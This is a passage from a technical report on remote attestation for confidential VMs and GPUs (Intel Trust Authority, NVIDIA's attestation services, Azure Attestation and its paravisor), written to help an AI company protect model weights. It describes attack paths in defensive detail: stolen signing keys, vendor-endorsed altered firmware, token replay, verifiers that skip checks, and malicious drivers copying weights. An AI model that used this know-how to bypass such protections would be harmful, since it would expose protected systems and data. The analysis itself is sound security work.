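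Since June 2025, Trust Authority customers have been able to import these values into their policies. Intel updates them automatically, so customers don't have to edit a policy each time Google changes its firmware. However, Google controls both the firmware and its expected measurement, while Intel checks that they match. If a government ordered Google to add a back door, Google could sign the new measurement like any other. Intel would presumably import it, and the altered VM would still satisfy the customer's unchanged policy.

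Someone who stole Google's signing key might be able to do the same thing. deeglaze, the developer who built the signing system, originally wanted to sign offline, using a hardware security module in a secure room. Google rejected this as too time-consuming. It now keeps a hardware-backed root key in its cloud key service and signs the measurements with software keys that it replaces frequently.

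A company can refuse the automatic updates and put a fixed list of measurements in its policy. New firmware would then fail attestation until somebody approved it, which gives the company time to ask questions. But nobody can tell from a hash what the firmware does, so a proper review would require the source code and a way to rebuild the same file from it.

Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) describes only manual collection for Azure. The customer runs Intel's tool on an Azure VM they believe to be good and records its measurement. This would reveal a later change but not a problem that was there from the start. Azure's evidence also reaches Intel through a paravisor and a virtual TPM, which raise their own questions of trust. Neither cloud supplies measurements for the operating system's kernel. The customer can collect those too, or settle for confirming that secure boot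 was on, which means the firmware checked the kernel's signature.

Intel's newer tokens have a field that shows whether a VM's firmware measurement matches a cloud provider's published values. The possible results include "gcp_compliant_cvm" and "azure_compliant_cvm". These mean only that the measurement is on the provider's own list. They are not Intel's assessment of the firmware, even though Intel signs the token.

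The security company CENSUS tested Trust Authority and NVIDIA's service on early-access Google machines with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but CENSUS could not independently verify some of the firmware on which the results depended. It also found that the way quotes are signed concentrates trust in the vendors. An independent verifier can't fix either problem, because it must rely on the same firmware and signatures.

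### Using Intel's result with Azure Key Vault

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key storage service, can restrict a key's release to machines whose attestation tokens meet a release policy. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* names one of Microsoft's attestation servers as the authority in its example policies and uses Microsoft's claim names. Key Vault compares the policy's authority with the token's issuer. An ordinary Intel token would fail these policies because it comes from a different issuer and uses different names for the same measurements.

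Intel's Microsoft Attestation Adapter Service is a separate set of interfaces designed to be compatible with Microsoft Azure Attestation (Intel, 2025). It puts Intel's appraisal into a token that existing Azure applications can read. Ordinary Intel tokens use the PS384 signature algorithm by default, but the adapter's tokens use RS256 for compatibility with those applications.

Microsoft has given conflicting answers on whether Key Vault accepts outside verifiers. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, Key Vault's premium and dedicated-hardware versions may work with any attestation server whose tokens have the expected structure and claims. The certificate that signs the tokens must come from DigiCert, the only public certificate authority that Key Vault trusts for this purpose. Intel's own certificate authority would not qualify, so the adapter presumably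 needs a DigiCert certificate. But Microsoft's FAQ about the same feature says that customers cannot bring their own attestation service and that Key Vault works only with Microsoft's. The FAQ may describe what Microsoft supports rather than everything the software can accept. A company would want to test the combination and get Microsoft to confirm it before relying on it to protect its weights.

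A common format would make most of this translation unnecessary. In 2024, engineers from both companies proposed one for TDX results. *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024) set out a shared list of claims, but that version of the draft expired in June 2025.

Even with a perfect adapter, Intel would only verify the machine, while Microsoft would still store the key, interpret the release policy and carry out the release. A company that chose Intel's verifier because it distrusted Microsoft would have to keep the key somewhere else, for instance in an on-premises key service, which Intel also supports.

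### SecretVM and its default policy

On May 18, 2026, SCRT Labs, the company behind the Secret Network blockchain, added Trust Authority to every SecretVM, its confidential VM product for TDX machines. Each VM now has a web address ending in /ita_jwt where anyone relying on the VM can fetch a token signed by Intel, according to SCRT Labs' *Verification by Default* (2026). SCRT Labs includes its own API key and policy, so the developer doesn't need an Intel account.

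The token also contains the fingerprint of the certificate that the VM uses for encrypted web connections. A user who fetches the token can compare this fingerprint with that of the certificate on their own connection. If the two match, the connection ends inside the attested VM. Without this check, an attacker could intercept the connection and pass along a genuine token from a VM that the user never reached.

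The default arrangement is convenient and better than no attestation, but SCRT Labs, the platform's provider, chooses the policy. SCRT Labs itself argues that verification should not require trust in the operator. A matched policy in the default token means that the VM meets SCRT Labs' conditions, which could be looser than the user's or could change. Users can't download the policy from Intel without an administrator's key to SCRT Labs' account, so SCRT Labs would need to publish it, along with its hash. Users can still ignore the policy result and compare the measurements in the token with their own reference values.

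Anyone who extracted the shared API key could request tokens for their own TDX machine, but Intel would put that machine's measurements in them. A token issued under the key therefore doesn't prove that a machine is a SecretVM. The larger risk is to availability, because if Intel blocked the key for misuse, every VM using the default could lose its tokens at the same time.

Secret Network's *Intel Trust Authority* explains how to replace the key and policy with one's own. SCRT Labs also lets an operator configure several key and policy pairs. The VM then returns a token for each, so a customer and an auditor can apply different policies to the same machine. According to the Secret Network documentation, Intel returns a token if the quote satisfies the user's policy, but by default Intel also returns one if it doesn't. A developer who followed the documentation literally might therefore accept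 a VM that had failed. The simple web request also has no place for the user's own nonce, so users have to judge the token's age by its timestamps unless they make a separate request to Intel with fresh evidence.

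## NVIDIA's remote attestation, reference measurement and revocation services

Intel Trust Authority forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA because only NVIDIA can supply the measurements that a healthy NVIDIA GPU should report. NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is the hosted verifier. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service publishes manifests, signed files of reference values for drivers and GPU firmware. The OCSP service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

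The RIM and OCSP services do roughly what Intel's PCS does for Intel processors. They never receive the GPU's report, but they supply collateral to every verifier of NVIDIA GPUs, including any that a customer runs. A fault in them would therefore affect more verifiers than a fault in NRAS.

NRAS opened in July 2023 with support for the H100, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. NVIDIA added support for NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs in a server, in August 2024 and for Blackwell GPUs in January 2025.

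### One GPU through all three services

Suppose the AI company's key service wants to check a single H100 before it releases the weights key. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, trace the procedure for a verifier that runs inside the confidential VM. The claims in NRAS's tokens cover the same checks, so an exchange with the hosted service goes roughly like this:

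1. The key service generates a 32-byte nonce and sends it to the VM, whose software passes it to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and some data that identifies its driver and firmware versions.

2. The VM's software collects the GPU's certificates. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it measures its security fuses, which are one-time switches inside the chip, and derives a separate attestation key from the measurements. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report.

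3. The software sends NRAS the nonce, the GPU's architecture, the report and the certificates. A request can include several GPUs.

4. NRAS follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks the OCSP service about them. It then checks the report's signature and nonce.

5. It uses the versions in the report to work out the names of two manifests and fetches them from the RIM service. One is for the driver and has a name like NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. The other is for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.

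6. It checks the signature on each manifest and asks the OCSP service about the certificates behind it.

7. It compares the GPU's measurements with the values in the manifests. Each manifest marks the records it covers as active, and NRAS returns an error if both cover the same record. A record can have more than one acceptable value.

8. It writes the results into a token and signs it.

NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* includes a sample manifest, an XML file that gives the GPU model, the software version and a numbered list of hashes with names such as "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1". NVIDIA says the hashes cover hardware settings, firmware, the GPU's state during and after startup, and microcode that the driver loads, but the sample doesn't show which hash covers what. Someone outside NVIDIA can use the file to find a mismatch but not to work out what has changed.

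NVIDIA generates the manifests as part of the driver and VBIOS builds. If an attacker inserted malicious code into the source before a build, the resulting firmware would probably have a matching manifest and a genuine NVIDIA signature, and no verifier that relied on the manifest could detect the change.

Anyone can list the available manifests. An IETF wiki page records a query from April 2025 that returned the names of manifests for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, switches and network cards. The page then examines one network card's manifest, which contains five measurements, including one that NVIDIA had not documented for that card. The link to the signer's certificate, which was valid for 15 years, was deep in the file, and the entry containing the measurements didn't identify the product they applied to. This makes it harder for an independent developer to write a verifier that reads the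 manifest correctly, though it doesn't make the manifest insecure.

### What the "driver" measurements cover

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes compiling and loading a modified NVIDIA kernel driver. The developer expected attestation to fail, but the measurements still matched the manifest.

A reply in the thread explains why. The GPU contains small processors that run their own firmware, and the kernel driver loads some of this firmware when it starts. The "driver" measurements cover that firmware after it reaches the GPU, but not the kernel driver itself, which runs on the CPU inside the VM.

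According to Gu and colleagues, the kernel driver negotiates encryption keys with the GPU. A malicious driver could copy the model's weights on their way to the GPU, and every GPU measurement would still be correct. The driver version in an NRAS token doesn't prove that NVIDIA's genuine kernel driver is installed. The AI company therefore has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation, by including it in the measured VM image or in a disk whose contents the measured software verifies.

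### Reading a token

NRAS returns one overall token and a separate token for each GPU or switch, in a standard format that NVIDIA calls a detached bundle. The overall token contains a SHA-256 hash of each device's token. A relying party should verify the overall token's signature, then hash each device token and compare the result with the hash in the overall token. Otherwise, someone could replace a failing GPU's token with one from another request.

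In June 2026 Intel published a sample of these claims for a server with Blackwell GPUs, copied into one of Intel's own tokens. The table shows the overall claims and those for the first GPU, with names shortened where several claims share a prefix.

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | The request as a whole passed |
| `submods` | one hash per GPU | Ties each GPU's claims to the overall token |
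| `iss` | NRAS's web address | The service that issued the claims |
| `eat_nonce` | 64 hexadecimal digits | The nonce for this attestation |
| `hwmodel`, `ueid` | GB100, a 48-digit number | The GPU's model and unique identity |
| `secboot`, `dbgstat` | true, disabled | Secure boot is on and debugging is off |
| `driver-version`, `vbios-version` | 590.48.01, 97.00.D9.00.35 | The versions used to find the manifests |
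| `report-signature-verified`, `report-nonce-match` | true, true | The GPU signed the report, and the report contains the nonce |
| `fwid-match` | true | The firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the report |
| `rim-fetched`, `rim-signature-verified`, `rim-version-match` | true for both manifests | NRAS found the right manifests, with valid signatures |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the manifests |
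| `report-cert-chain` | valid, good, expires 9999 | The status of the GPU's own certificates |
| `driver-rim-cert-chain` | valid, good, expires December 8, 2027 | The status of the driver manifest's certificates |
| `vbios-rim-cert-chain` | valid, good, expires October 17, 2027 | The status of the VBIOS manifest's certificates |
| `attestation-warning` | null | NRAS has no warning to give |

The key service, as the relying party, still has to compare `eat_nonce` with the nonce it generated, because the nonce claim shows only that the report contains the nonce from the request to NRAS.

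The key service also has to check whether the driver is recent enough. Intel's tokens include a status for this, but NVIDIA's include only version numbers. A driver with a published flaw can therefore pass with every claim true, as long as NVIDIA hasn't revoked its manifest. As with AMD firmware, the company has to set its own minimum version.

In the sample, the GPU's certificates last until the end of the year 9999, so in practice only revocation can end the GPU's identity. The manifests' certificates expire in late 2027. Unless NVIDIA re-signs those manifests, a server that still has the same VBIOS in November 2027 will probably fail attestation, even if it passed in September. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises customers to update to a version with valid certificates in this case.

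Companies also need to know which version of the claims they are reading, because NVIDIA has changed the meaning of some claims without renaming them. In version 2.0, a true value for `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified` requires a valid signature, the right driver version and a successful revocation check. In version 3.0, the same claim covers only the signature, and separate claims cover the other checks. A policy that relied on this claim for the revocation check could therefore lose that check when the company moved from version 2.0 to 3.0. The overall result gives some protection, so a policy should check it as well as the individual claims.

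NVIDIA's claim definitions can also omit its newer products. The supported-architecture claim is defined as true only for Ampere and Hopper GPUs, but it is true in Intel's Blackwell sample.

### What happens when NVIDIA revokes a certificate

NRAS checks three certificate chains for revocation, one each for the GPU, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest. The consequences of a revoked certificate depend on which chain contains it.

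NVIDIA can reject a single GPU, wherever it is, by revoking its identity certificate. Intel can also reject a single device, but AMD cannot. NVIDIA's guide for its Python tools advises users to stop using a device whose certificate has been revoked and get a replacement.

When NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind a manifest, it withdraws that software version for everyone. The guide describes the driver or VBIOS as "no longer usable" and tells users to switch to an unrevoked version. Affected machines at every cloud can then no longer pass attestation to get their keys, as happens when Intel revokes a firmware level. Revoking a certificate higher in the chain could withdraw many versions at once.

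Revocation can take effect quickly. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service includes a sample response from September 11, 2024 that was valid for one day. A verifier that accepts stored responses could therefore go on approving a withdrawn driver for about a day, while one that sends a nonce with each query gets a current answer. The default policy in NVIDIA's newer software requires a matching nonce and the status "good", according to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, so it rejects "unknown". NRAS also has an error code for the "unknown" status.

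The OCSP service signs its responses with a key that has its own certificate. In the sample, this certificate lasts three years and carries a standard marking that exempts it from revocation checks. Anyone who stole the key could report withdrawn manifests under the same issuer as good until the certificate expired, unless NVIDIA found another way to make verifiers distrust it. The sample key belongs to a responder for Hopper reference values, so its theft would not automatically affect other products.

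#### Certificate hold

NVIDIA gives some certificates the status "certificate hold". In the standard for internet certificates, a hold is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA uses it to mark the manifests of pre-release drivers, which customers may want to test before the final version.

NRAS originally passed GPUs with a held manifest. Since version 3.3 (December 5, 2024), it has rejected such GPUs by default. To accept pre-release drivers, a client has to add a header to its request. NVIDIA's local verification tools have a matching option.

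If the client opts in, attestation can succeed with a warning, which the token carries in `x-nvidia-attestation-warning`. A key service that reads only the overall result could miss the warning and release the weights key to a server with a pre-release driver. A failed attestation produces a false overall result or an error code with no claims.

In the passport pattern, the VM's software controls whether the header is added, as it does with Intel's PolicyMustMatch option. NVIDIA's definition of the warning claim is also unclear. It refers to a message but lists the possible values as true and false, and Intel's sample has null. A key service that uses version 3.0 claims would do better to also read the revocation reason for each certificate chain.

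### The repaired Hopper GPUs

An NVIDIA advisory describes healthy GPUs that failed attestation. Hopper GPUs access their high-bandwidth memory through several channels. When a channel develops a fault, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable it by setting fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, and the owner doesn't have to return it.

However, the repair also changes the measurements that the GPU reports, and the older drivers didn't recognize the new state as valid. Repaired GPUs therefore failed with a measurement mismatch, although nobody had compromised them. The advisory lists driver versions 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113 as affected, although the range in its title ends at 550.90.12. NVIDIA recommends version 550.127.05 or later, which handles repaired GPUs correctly.

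NVIDIA's general troubleshooting guide lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of a mismatch. It tells users to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, then to stop using the device if the failure continues. A customer who followed these steps without changing the driver would have stopped using a working GPU. The advisory instead tells customers to show it to their security teams as confirmation that the failures come from a known hardware change.

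But the advisory alone isn't enough to confirm that a memory repair caused a particular GPU's failure. It doesn't identify which measurement a repair changes or what the new value should be. A tampered GPU with one of the five drivers would produce the same kind of error, and a security team that had read the advisory might accept it. Upgrading the driver to 550.127.05 is a better test. If the GPU still fails, a memory repair probably isn't the reason.

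If it passes, the company learns that NVIDIA's newer reference data accepts the GPU's state, but still can't check for itself that the difference is a disabled memory channel. NVIDIA designed the repair, decided that a repaired GPU was acceptable, published the expected values and explained the failures. The explanation is plausible, but the company has no independent source for any part of it. A failure that withholds a key is much safer than a false pass, but NVIDIA could also add a maliciously altered state to a manifest in the same way, just as Google could endorse altered VM firmware.

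A company can gather some evidence of its own by asking the server's operator for the GPU's repair record and matching it to the GPU's unique identity. It can also compare failing GPUs, since a memory repair should affect the same few measurements each time. NVIDIA's version 1.0 claims helped with this comparison because they listed the mismatched records and their values. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit these, so the company may need to run NVIDIA's local tool to get the record numbers. The company could also save copies of the manifests to check whether NVIDIA had changed the accepted values for a driver after releasing it.

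### What outside researchers could and could not establish

Attestation shows that a GPU's firmware is the firmware NVIDIA expects, but not that the firmware is secure. Independent researchers could help assess its security if they could see how the GPU works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to work this out by studying H100s. Only NVIDIA's kernel modules were open source, so the researchers modified them to record what passed between the CPU and the GPU. They filled in the rest from patents, presentations, forum posts and their own guesses, which they label as speculation.

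They could test some of the protection directly. A host computer normally configures a GPU through control registers, and confidential mode is supposed to hide most of these from the host. The researchers read the whole 16-megabyte register range on two GPUs, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 0.02% did, while 99.78% returned zero. The firewall works, but 1,042 fields remained readable. The researchers couldn't determine what most of these registers do and called on NVIDIA to explain them and why they need to be accessible.

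The researchers also found information leaking through the memory that the VM and GPU use to exchange messages. The contents of commands are encrypted but their headers are not, so a host that read the headers could often infer the type of command. The time a transfer took also roughly indicated its size. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than the small ones. These leaks don't expose model weights directly, and nothing the researchers describe would let an attacker forge a GPU's report. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

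Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which security processor in the GPU produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents describe one, while an NVIDIA presentation suggests that it is another. They point out that the user sees the same procedure either way, and that both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. Still, outsiders don't know for certain which component they are trusting to describe the others. The researchers also couldn't find out how NVIDIA installs or updates the firmware of the processor named in the patents. They assume that another processor checks the firmware's signature before starting it.

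NVIDIA's CUDA user-mode driver, which launches AI computations, is also closed-source. The researchers intercepted its encryption calls and identified the keys it used, but could only suggest how it protects the commands and data it sends. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory while running. It relies on access controls instead, because NVIDIA assumes in its threat model that opening the GPU package and probing the memory connections is impractical.

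The study covered single H100s, because the Hopper release at the time had multi-GPU confidential mode disabled. Larger servers add components that a token may not cover. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines the Blackwell B300, whose GPUs can be divided among several customers while they share the same NVSwitches. Host software called the Fabric Manager controls how the switches route traffic. A customer can verify the CPU evidence, the GPU's confidential mode and the health of the connections as they appear from the VM, but can't yet get attestation evidence for the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables it sets. Encryption between GPUs should limit what a dishonest operator could learn by changing the routes, but each GPU could still pass attestation after such a change.

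### Licensing and data collection

NVIDIA also requires a paid enterprise license for commercial use of its verifier and reference data, under terms last modified on September 4 (NVIDIA, 2026). Development is free, but a company must buy a license before it offers or distributes a product that uses the services. The license lets a cloud provider include the services in what it sells, and it comes with a service-level agreement that free users don't get.

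Under these terms, the attestation software, all three services, and NVIDIA's drivers and CUDA are one product. A company that runs its own verifier instead of using NRAS may still be bound by the license, because it still needs manifests and revocation data. Licensed customers have to keep usage records for at least three years after their subscription ends, and NVIDIA or an independent auditor can normally inspect them once a year.

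In January 2025, NVIDIA (2025) issued terms for free research use that prohibited production use. They also required written approval to use the services' output to develop competing products. That requirement could have discouraged someone from building an independent verifier, depending on what NVIDIA considered a competitor. The 2026 terms don't repeat it, but they supplement a longer license agreement that contains other conditions.

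NVIDIA collects the evidence sent to its attestation services, along with information about the request and usage data from its software. It may also collect IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. It says it uses the addresses and GPU identities to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It also says it deletes the data when it no longer needs it for these purposes, but the terms set no fixed period for deletion.

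NVIDIA could use such data to work out when a particular GPU was attested, which software version it had and which network the request came from. Over time, this could reveal the approximate size of a provider's confidential fleet and how often the provider restarts its servers. Routing requests through the key service or Intel would hide the VM's address from NVIDIA, but not the GPU's identity. A local verifier avoids sending the GPU's report to NVIDIA, but if it queries the OCSP service directly, it still has to identify the certificates it is checking.

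Under the terms, NVIDIA may collect the "device unique identity key pair", which, taken literally, includes the private key. Anyone with a GPU's private identity key could certify a false attestation key and impersonate the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, however, only a security processor inside the GPU can read that key. NVIDIA's privacy notice for NRAS refers only to the device's "unique identity" and certificates, and verification needs only the public key. The phrase is probably careless drafting, but a company with valuable weights could reasonably ask NVIDIA to correct it.

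The terms also bar a cloud provider from prohibiting its customers, directly or indirectly, from using NVIDIA's confidential computing services themselves. The AI company can therefore send a rented GPU's evidence to NRAS instead of relying on the provider's report of the result, although this right doesn't make direct commercial use free. The restriction is part of the provider's contract with NVIDIA, so the AI company may not be able to enforce it on its own. It would be safer for the company to include the same right in its contract with the provider.

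## Microsoft Azure Attestation and the paravisor in Azure confidential VMs

Microsoft Azure Attestation is the hosted verifier for Microsoft's Azure cloud. It checks machines that Microsoft runs, whereas Intel's and NVIDIA's verifiers check chips that those companies make. Microsoft also supplies the paravisor, a software layer that runs inside most Azure confidential VMs and handles nearly all of their evidence. What an Azure token proves therefore depends on the paravisor as much as on the attestation service.

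According to Microsoft, Azure Attestation accepts evidence from SGX enclaves, enclaves built on virtualization-based security (a Windows feature), TPMs, ordinary VMs with secure boot and a virtual TPM, and confidential VMs. It converts the evidence into claims, checks them against a policy and signs a token. It performs the critical steps inside an SGX enclave, which is meant to keep Microsoft's staff from interfering.

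That list doesn't include GPU reports. Microsoft's H100 confidential VMs combine fourth-generation AMD EPYC processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, but Azure Attestation can assess the VM but not the GPU. The AI company's software in the VM therefore has to get a result for the GPU separately, from NVIDIA's service or a local tool, and ask for the weights key only if the GPU passes.

### Shared and private providers

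Customers use the service through an attestation provider, which has its own web address and policy. Microsoft runs shared providers for its regions, and customers can also create private ones.

A private provider's policy can restrict which machines get a token, whereas Intel Trust Authority applies such a restriction only on request. A token from the company's own provider therefore shows that the VM met the company's conditions, as long as nobody has loosened them. The token includes a hash of the policy, so the relying party can check whether the policy has changed.

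A token from a shared provider shows only that the VM met the provider's general policy. All customers of that provider get tokens with the same issuer, so the issuer's name doesn't distinguish the AI company's VM from another customer's.

### Starting a VM with an encrypted disk

A TPM is a security chip that records measurements during startup and signs them. A confidential VM on Azure has a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software version that runs in the paravisor. The vTPM also guards the key to the VM's disk, so it has to be working before the operating system can load. Microsoft and Perezvargas (2023), in *Confidential VMs on Azure*, describe the startup of a VM with an encrypted disk, which goes roughly like this:

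1. Azure's host software loads the paravisor and the UEFI firmware, the program that will later start the operating system. The processor measures what the host has loaded and seals the VM against further changes by the host.

2. The paravisor starts first. It requests a report from the hardware and sends it to Azure Attestation.

3. Azure Attestation validates the measurements in the report and returns a token.

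4. Azure Key Vault, or Managed HSM, Microsoft's key store on dedicated hardware, receives the token and releases a key.

5. This key decrypts the vTPM's saved state, which Azure keeps in a file between boots.

6. The paravisor hands control to the UEFI firmware. Secure boot checks the signature on each startup component, and the firmware records the component's hash in the vTPM.

7. If the firmware, its settings and the startup components are unaltered, the vTPM releases the disk key. The disk opens and the operating system starts.

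The customer doesn't have to do anything, and the whole sequence repeats at every boot. It also puts Azure Attestation in the boot path. Perezvargas states that any failure in the verification stops the VM from booting, and a VM that gets no answer has no token to exchange for its key. This applies even to a company that never uses Azure Attestation for its own secrets and checks its VMs with Intel's service instead. (In November 2026 Microsoft added a preview feature for its Intel-based VMs, local sealing, that lets a VM restart without the attestation and key services, according to Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*.)

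The attestation in step 3 happens before the operating system loads, so it can't cover the operating system. For the weights key, the company needs a second attestation, which software in the running VM requests. Microsoft calls this guest attestation.

### A key-release policy, line by line

A company that keeps its weights key in Azure attaches a release policy to the key. Microsoft's example policy for an AMD-based VM has one authority and two conditions.

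| Line in the policy | Value | What Key Vault does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | 1.0.0 | Identifies the version of the policy |
| `anyOf` | A list with one entry | Requires at least one of the listed authorities to match |
| `authority` | The web address of the shared provider for West Europe | Compares it with `iss`, the issuer named in the token |
| `allOf` | A list with two conditions | Requires both conditions to hold |
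| `claim`, `equals` | `x-ms-attestation-type` is `sevsnpvm` | Requires Azure Attestation to have found a genuine AMD SEV-SNP processor |
| `claim`, `equals` | `x-ms-compliance-status` is `azure-compliant-cvm` | Requires Azure Attestation to have found a compliant Azure confidential VM |

The authority has to match exactly. If the company moved the VM to another region and its software started using the shared provider there, the new tokens would have a different issuer. Even if the VM was healthy, Key Vault would reject them until the company added a second authority to the `anyOf` list.

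If the policy is satisfied, Key Vault encrypts the weights key before sending it, using the first public RSA key marked for encryption in the token's `x-ms-runtime` section. In Microsoft's sample token, that public key is called `TpmEphemeralEncryptionKey`. The name suggests that the vTPM holds the matching private key, in which case the weights key reaches the VM through the paravisor.

Any compliant AMD confidential VM with a token from that shared provider would satisfy the example policy, including another customer's VM or one with a modified operating system. Only an ordinary access permission limits the key's release to the company's own VM. Microsoft's guide gives the VM an Azure identity and allows only that identity to request the key. An attacker with the company's administrator account could therefore grant the same permission to a confidential VM of their own.

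The company can make this harder by naming a private provider as the authority and adding conditions. These conditions could use the sample token's claims for secure boot, the VM's unique identifier, the launch measurement and the hash of the provider's policy. But a release policy can only test claims for equality, so a company that wanted AMD microcode at version 115 or later would have to list each acceptable version or put the minimum in its private provider's policy.

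The sample token also can't tie the key to the company's inference software. It lists the vTPM registers that Azure Attestation examined (0 to 7), but not their values. Those registers mainly cover the firmware, the boot loader and the secure boot settings, while the usual Linux boot loader records the kernel in registers 8 and 9. To require one exact software image, the company would have to examine the vTPM's evidence itself or use a verifier that reports the register values.

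The release policy in the guide's sample response is mutable by default, so an administrator can change it later. Tokens are valid for eight hours by default, compared with five minutes in Intel's samples. The guide's script requests a token without a nonce, and the release policy can't require a fresh nonce because it compares claims only with fixed values. Someone who stole a token and the VM's access credential could present the token until it expired, but they couldn't read the weights key they received, because it would be encrypted to the VM's key. The longer-lasting risk is that Key Vault keeps accepting a VM for hours after Azure Attestation would have stopped approving it.

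### What the paravisor does

Most operating systems are designed to trust the host to emulate devices, deliver interrupts and store firmware settings. In a confidential VM the host is a possible attacker, so either the operating system has to change or a software layer has to sit between it and the host. Microsoft built such a layer, the paravisor, so that customers could move existing systems to Azure almost unmodified.

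In the presentation *OpenHCL*, Microsoft engineer Oo defines a paravisor as firmware that runs inside the guest at a higher privilege level. It emulates hardware for operating systems that don't fully support confidential computing, such as Windows and older versions of Linux. It also provides the vTPM and translates between types of storage device. According to Perezvargas, it checks interrupts from the host before passing them on and manages the firmware settings that neither the host nor the guest should be able to alter secretly.

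AMD processors enforce the separation in hardware with four privilege levels inside the VM, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. Microsoft's sample token lists the software that requested the hardware report at level 0, where the paravisor runs. Malware in the guest operating system can't read the vTPM's keys, which are kept at that level.

The guest has no matching protection from the paravisor. Perezvargas compares the paravisor to a nested hypervisor, and software in that position can read the guest's memory. The paravisor could therefore copy the AI company's weights key if the key is in the VM's memory. Microsoft describes the elements that Azure manages as outside the TCB. That is true of the hypervisor and host operating system, but the paravisor is inside the TCB, and customers can't replace it with their own.

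Perezvargas mentions that an operating system that fully supports confidential computing can run on Azure without a paravisor. A customer who chooses this option loses the paravisor's services, including the vTPM.

### From the hardware report to the operating system

The processor measures only what the host loads at the start, so its report can't describe the operating system. The vTPM can, but it is a piece of software, and a verifier has no reason to believe its signature without something from the hardware. Microsoft connects the two by putting the vTPM's public key under the hardware's signature:

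1. The processor measures the paravisor and the UEFI firmware.

2. The paravisor provides the vTPM with an attestation key (AK), which the vTPM uses to sign its evidence.

3. The paravisor writes the public half of the AK into a block of text called the runtime claims. The block also contains a second vTPM key, some of the VM's settings, such as whether secure boot is on, and the VM's identifier.

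4. The paravisor hashes the runtime claims and requests a hardware report with the hash in the field for user data. The processor signs the report, which now covers both the paravisor's measurement and the AK.

5. As the operating system starts, the vTPM collects the measurements in its Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can't set a PCR directly. It can only extend it, so that new value = hash(old value, measurement). The final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

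6. When a verifier asks for evidence, the vTPM signs the PCR values with the AK. The result is called a TPM quote, and it can include the verifier's nonce.

The verifier follows the certificates from AMD or Intel to the hardware report and checks the report's signature. It hashes the runtime claims and compares the result with the hash in the report to confirm that the AK in the claims is the right one. It then uses the AK to check the TPM quote. Next, it replays the VM's event log, a list of everything measured, and confirms that the log produces the quoted PCR values. After that, it can look up individual entries, such as the kernel's hash.

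If a verifier skips the comparison of hashes, an attacker could combine a genuine hardware report with runtime claims containing their own key, then sign any PCR values they liked. Azure's evidence begins with a 32-byte header that the hardware's signature doesn't cover, so a verifier shouldn't base any decision on it.

#### Old reports and new nonces

*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025), a review of confidential VMs at the three largest clouds, found that Azure's paravisor requests the hardware report while the VM is loading and stores it in the vTPM. Later requests return the stored copy, and the researchers found no way to put a nonce in it. The nonce in an Azure Attestation token therefore shows that the token is new, but the hardware report behind it may be as old as the VM's last boot. Microsoft's sample token is consistent with this, since the timestamp on the VM's configuration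 is 14.5 minutes earlier than the token's time of issue.

A nonce in the TPM quote closes most of the gap by showing that the vTPM signed recently. The remaining risk is a stolen AK. The vTPM keeps the same AK across reboots, so a thief could sign new quotes with it and attach the old hardware report, which would still match.

Microsoft's documented evidence format has a 64-byte field for data from the guest. This data becomes part of the runtime claims, whose hash is included in the hardware report. The field looks like a place for a nonce, contrary to what the review found, but it may be newer than the version the reviewers studied. A company could test this by writing a nonce to the field and checking whether the next report is newly signed and contains it.

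### What rests on Microsoft's word

A customer can establish from the hardware alone that a genuine AMD or Intel processor with given firmware levels is running the VM, that the VM has a given launch measurement, and that the software with that measurement presented a given AK. Anything else the customer wants to establish about the VM depends on what that software does.

Confidential VMs are designed to stop an attack in which a rogue Azure administrator starts the VM with a modified paravisor. The processor would report a different measurement, and any verifier with the correct reference value would reject the VM.

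If Microsoft itself approved the modified version, the customer would have the same problem as with Google's VM firmware. The VM would presumably still be `azure-compliant-cvm`. A company that had put the old launch measurement in its release policy would at least notice the change, because Key Vault would stop releasing the weights key. But if the flaw was in the approved paravisor from the beginning, the evidence would not change.

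Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that customers had to trust Azure implicitly, because the paravisor and the guest firmware were closed source and nobody outside Microsoft could reproduce the measurement. They concluded the same about the PCR values, which a customer can check against the expected software only by assuming that the vTPM recorded them correctly.

According to the review, the customer can't assign the VM an identity of their choosing before it starts. The launch measurement doesn't distinguish one VM from another because it covers only Microsoft's firmware. The identifier in the token comes from the runtime claims, so the customer relies on the paravisor to identify the VM correctly.

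#### The certificate for the vTPM's key

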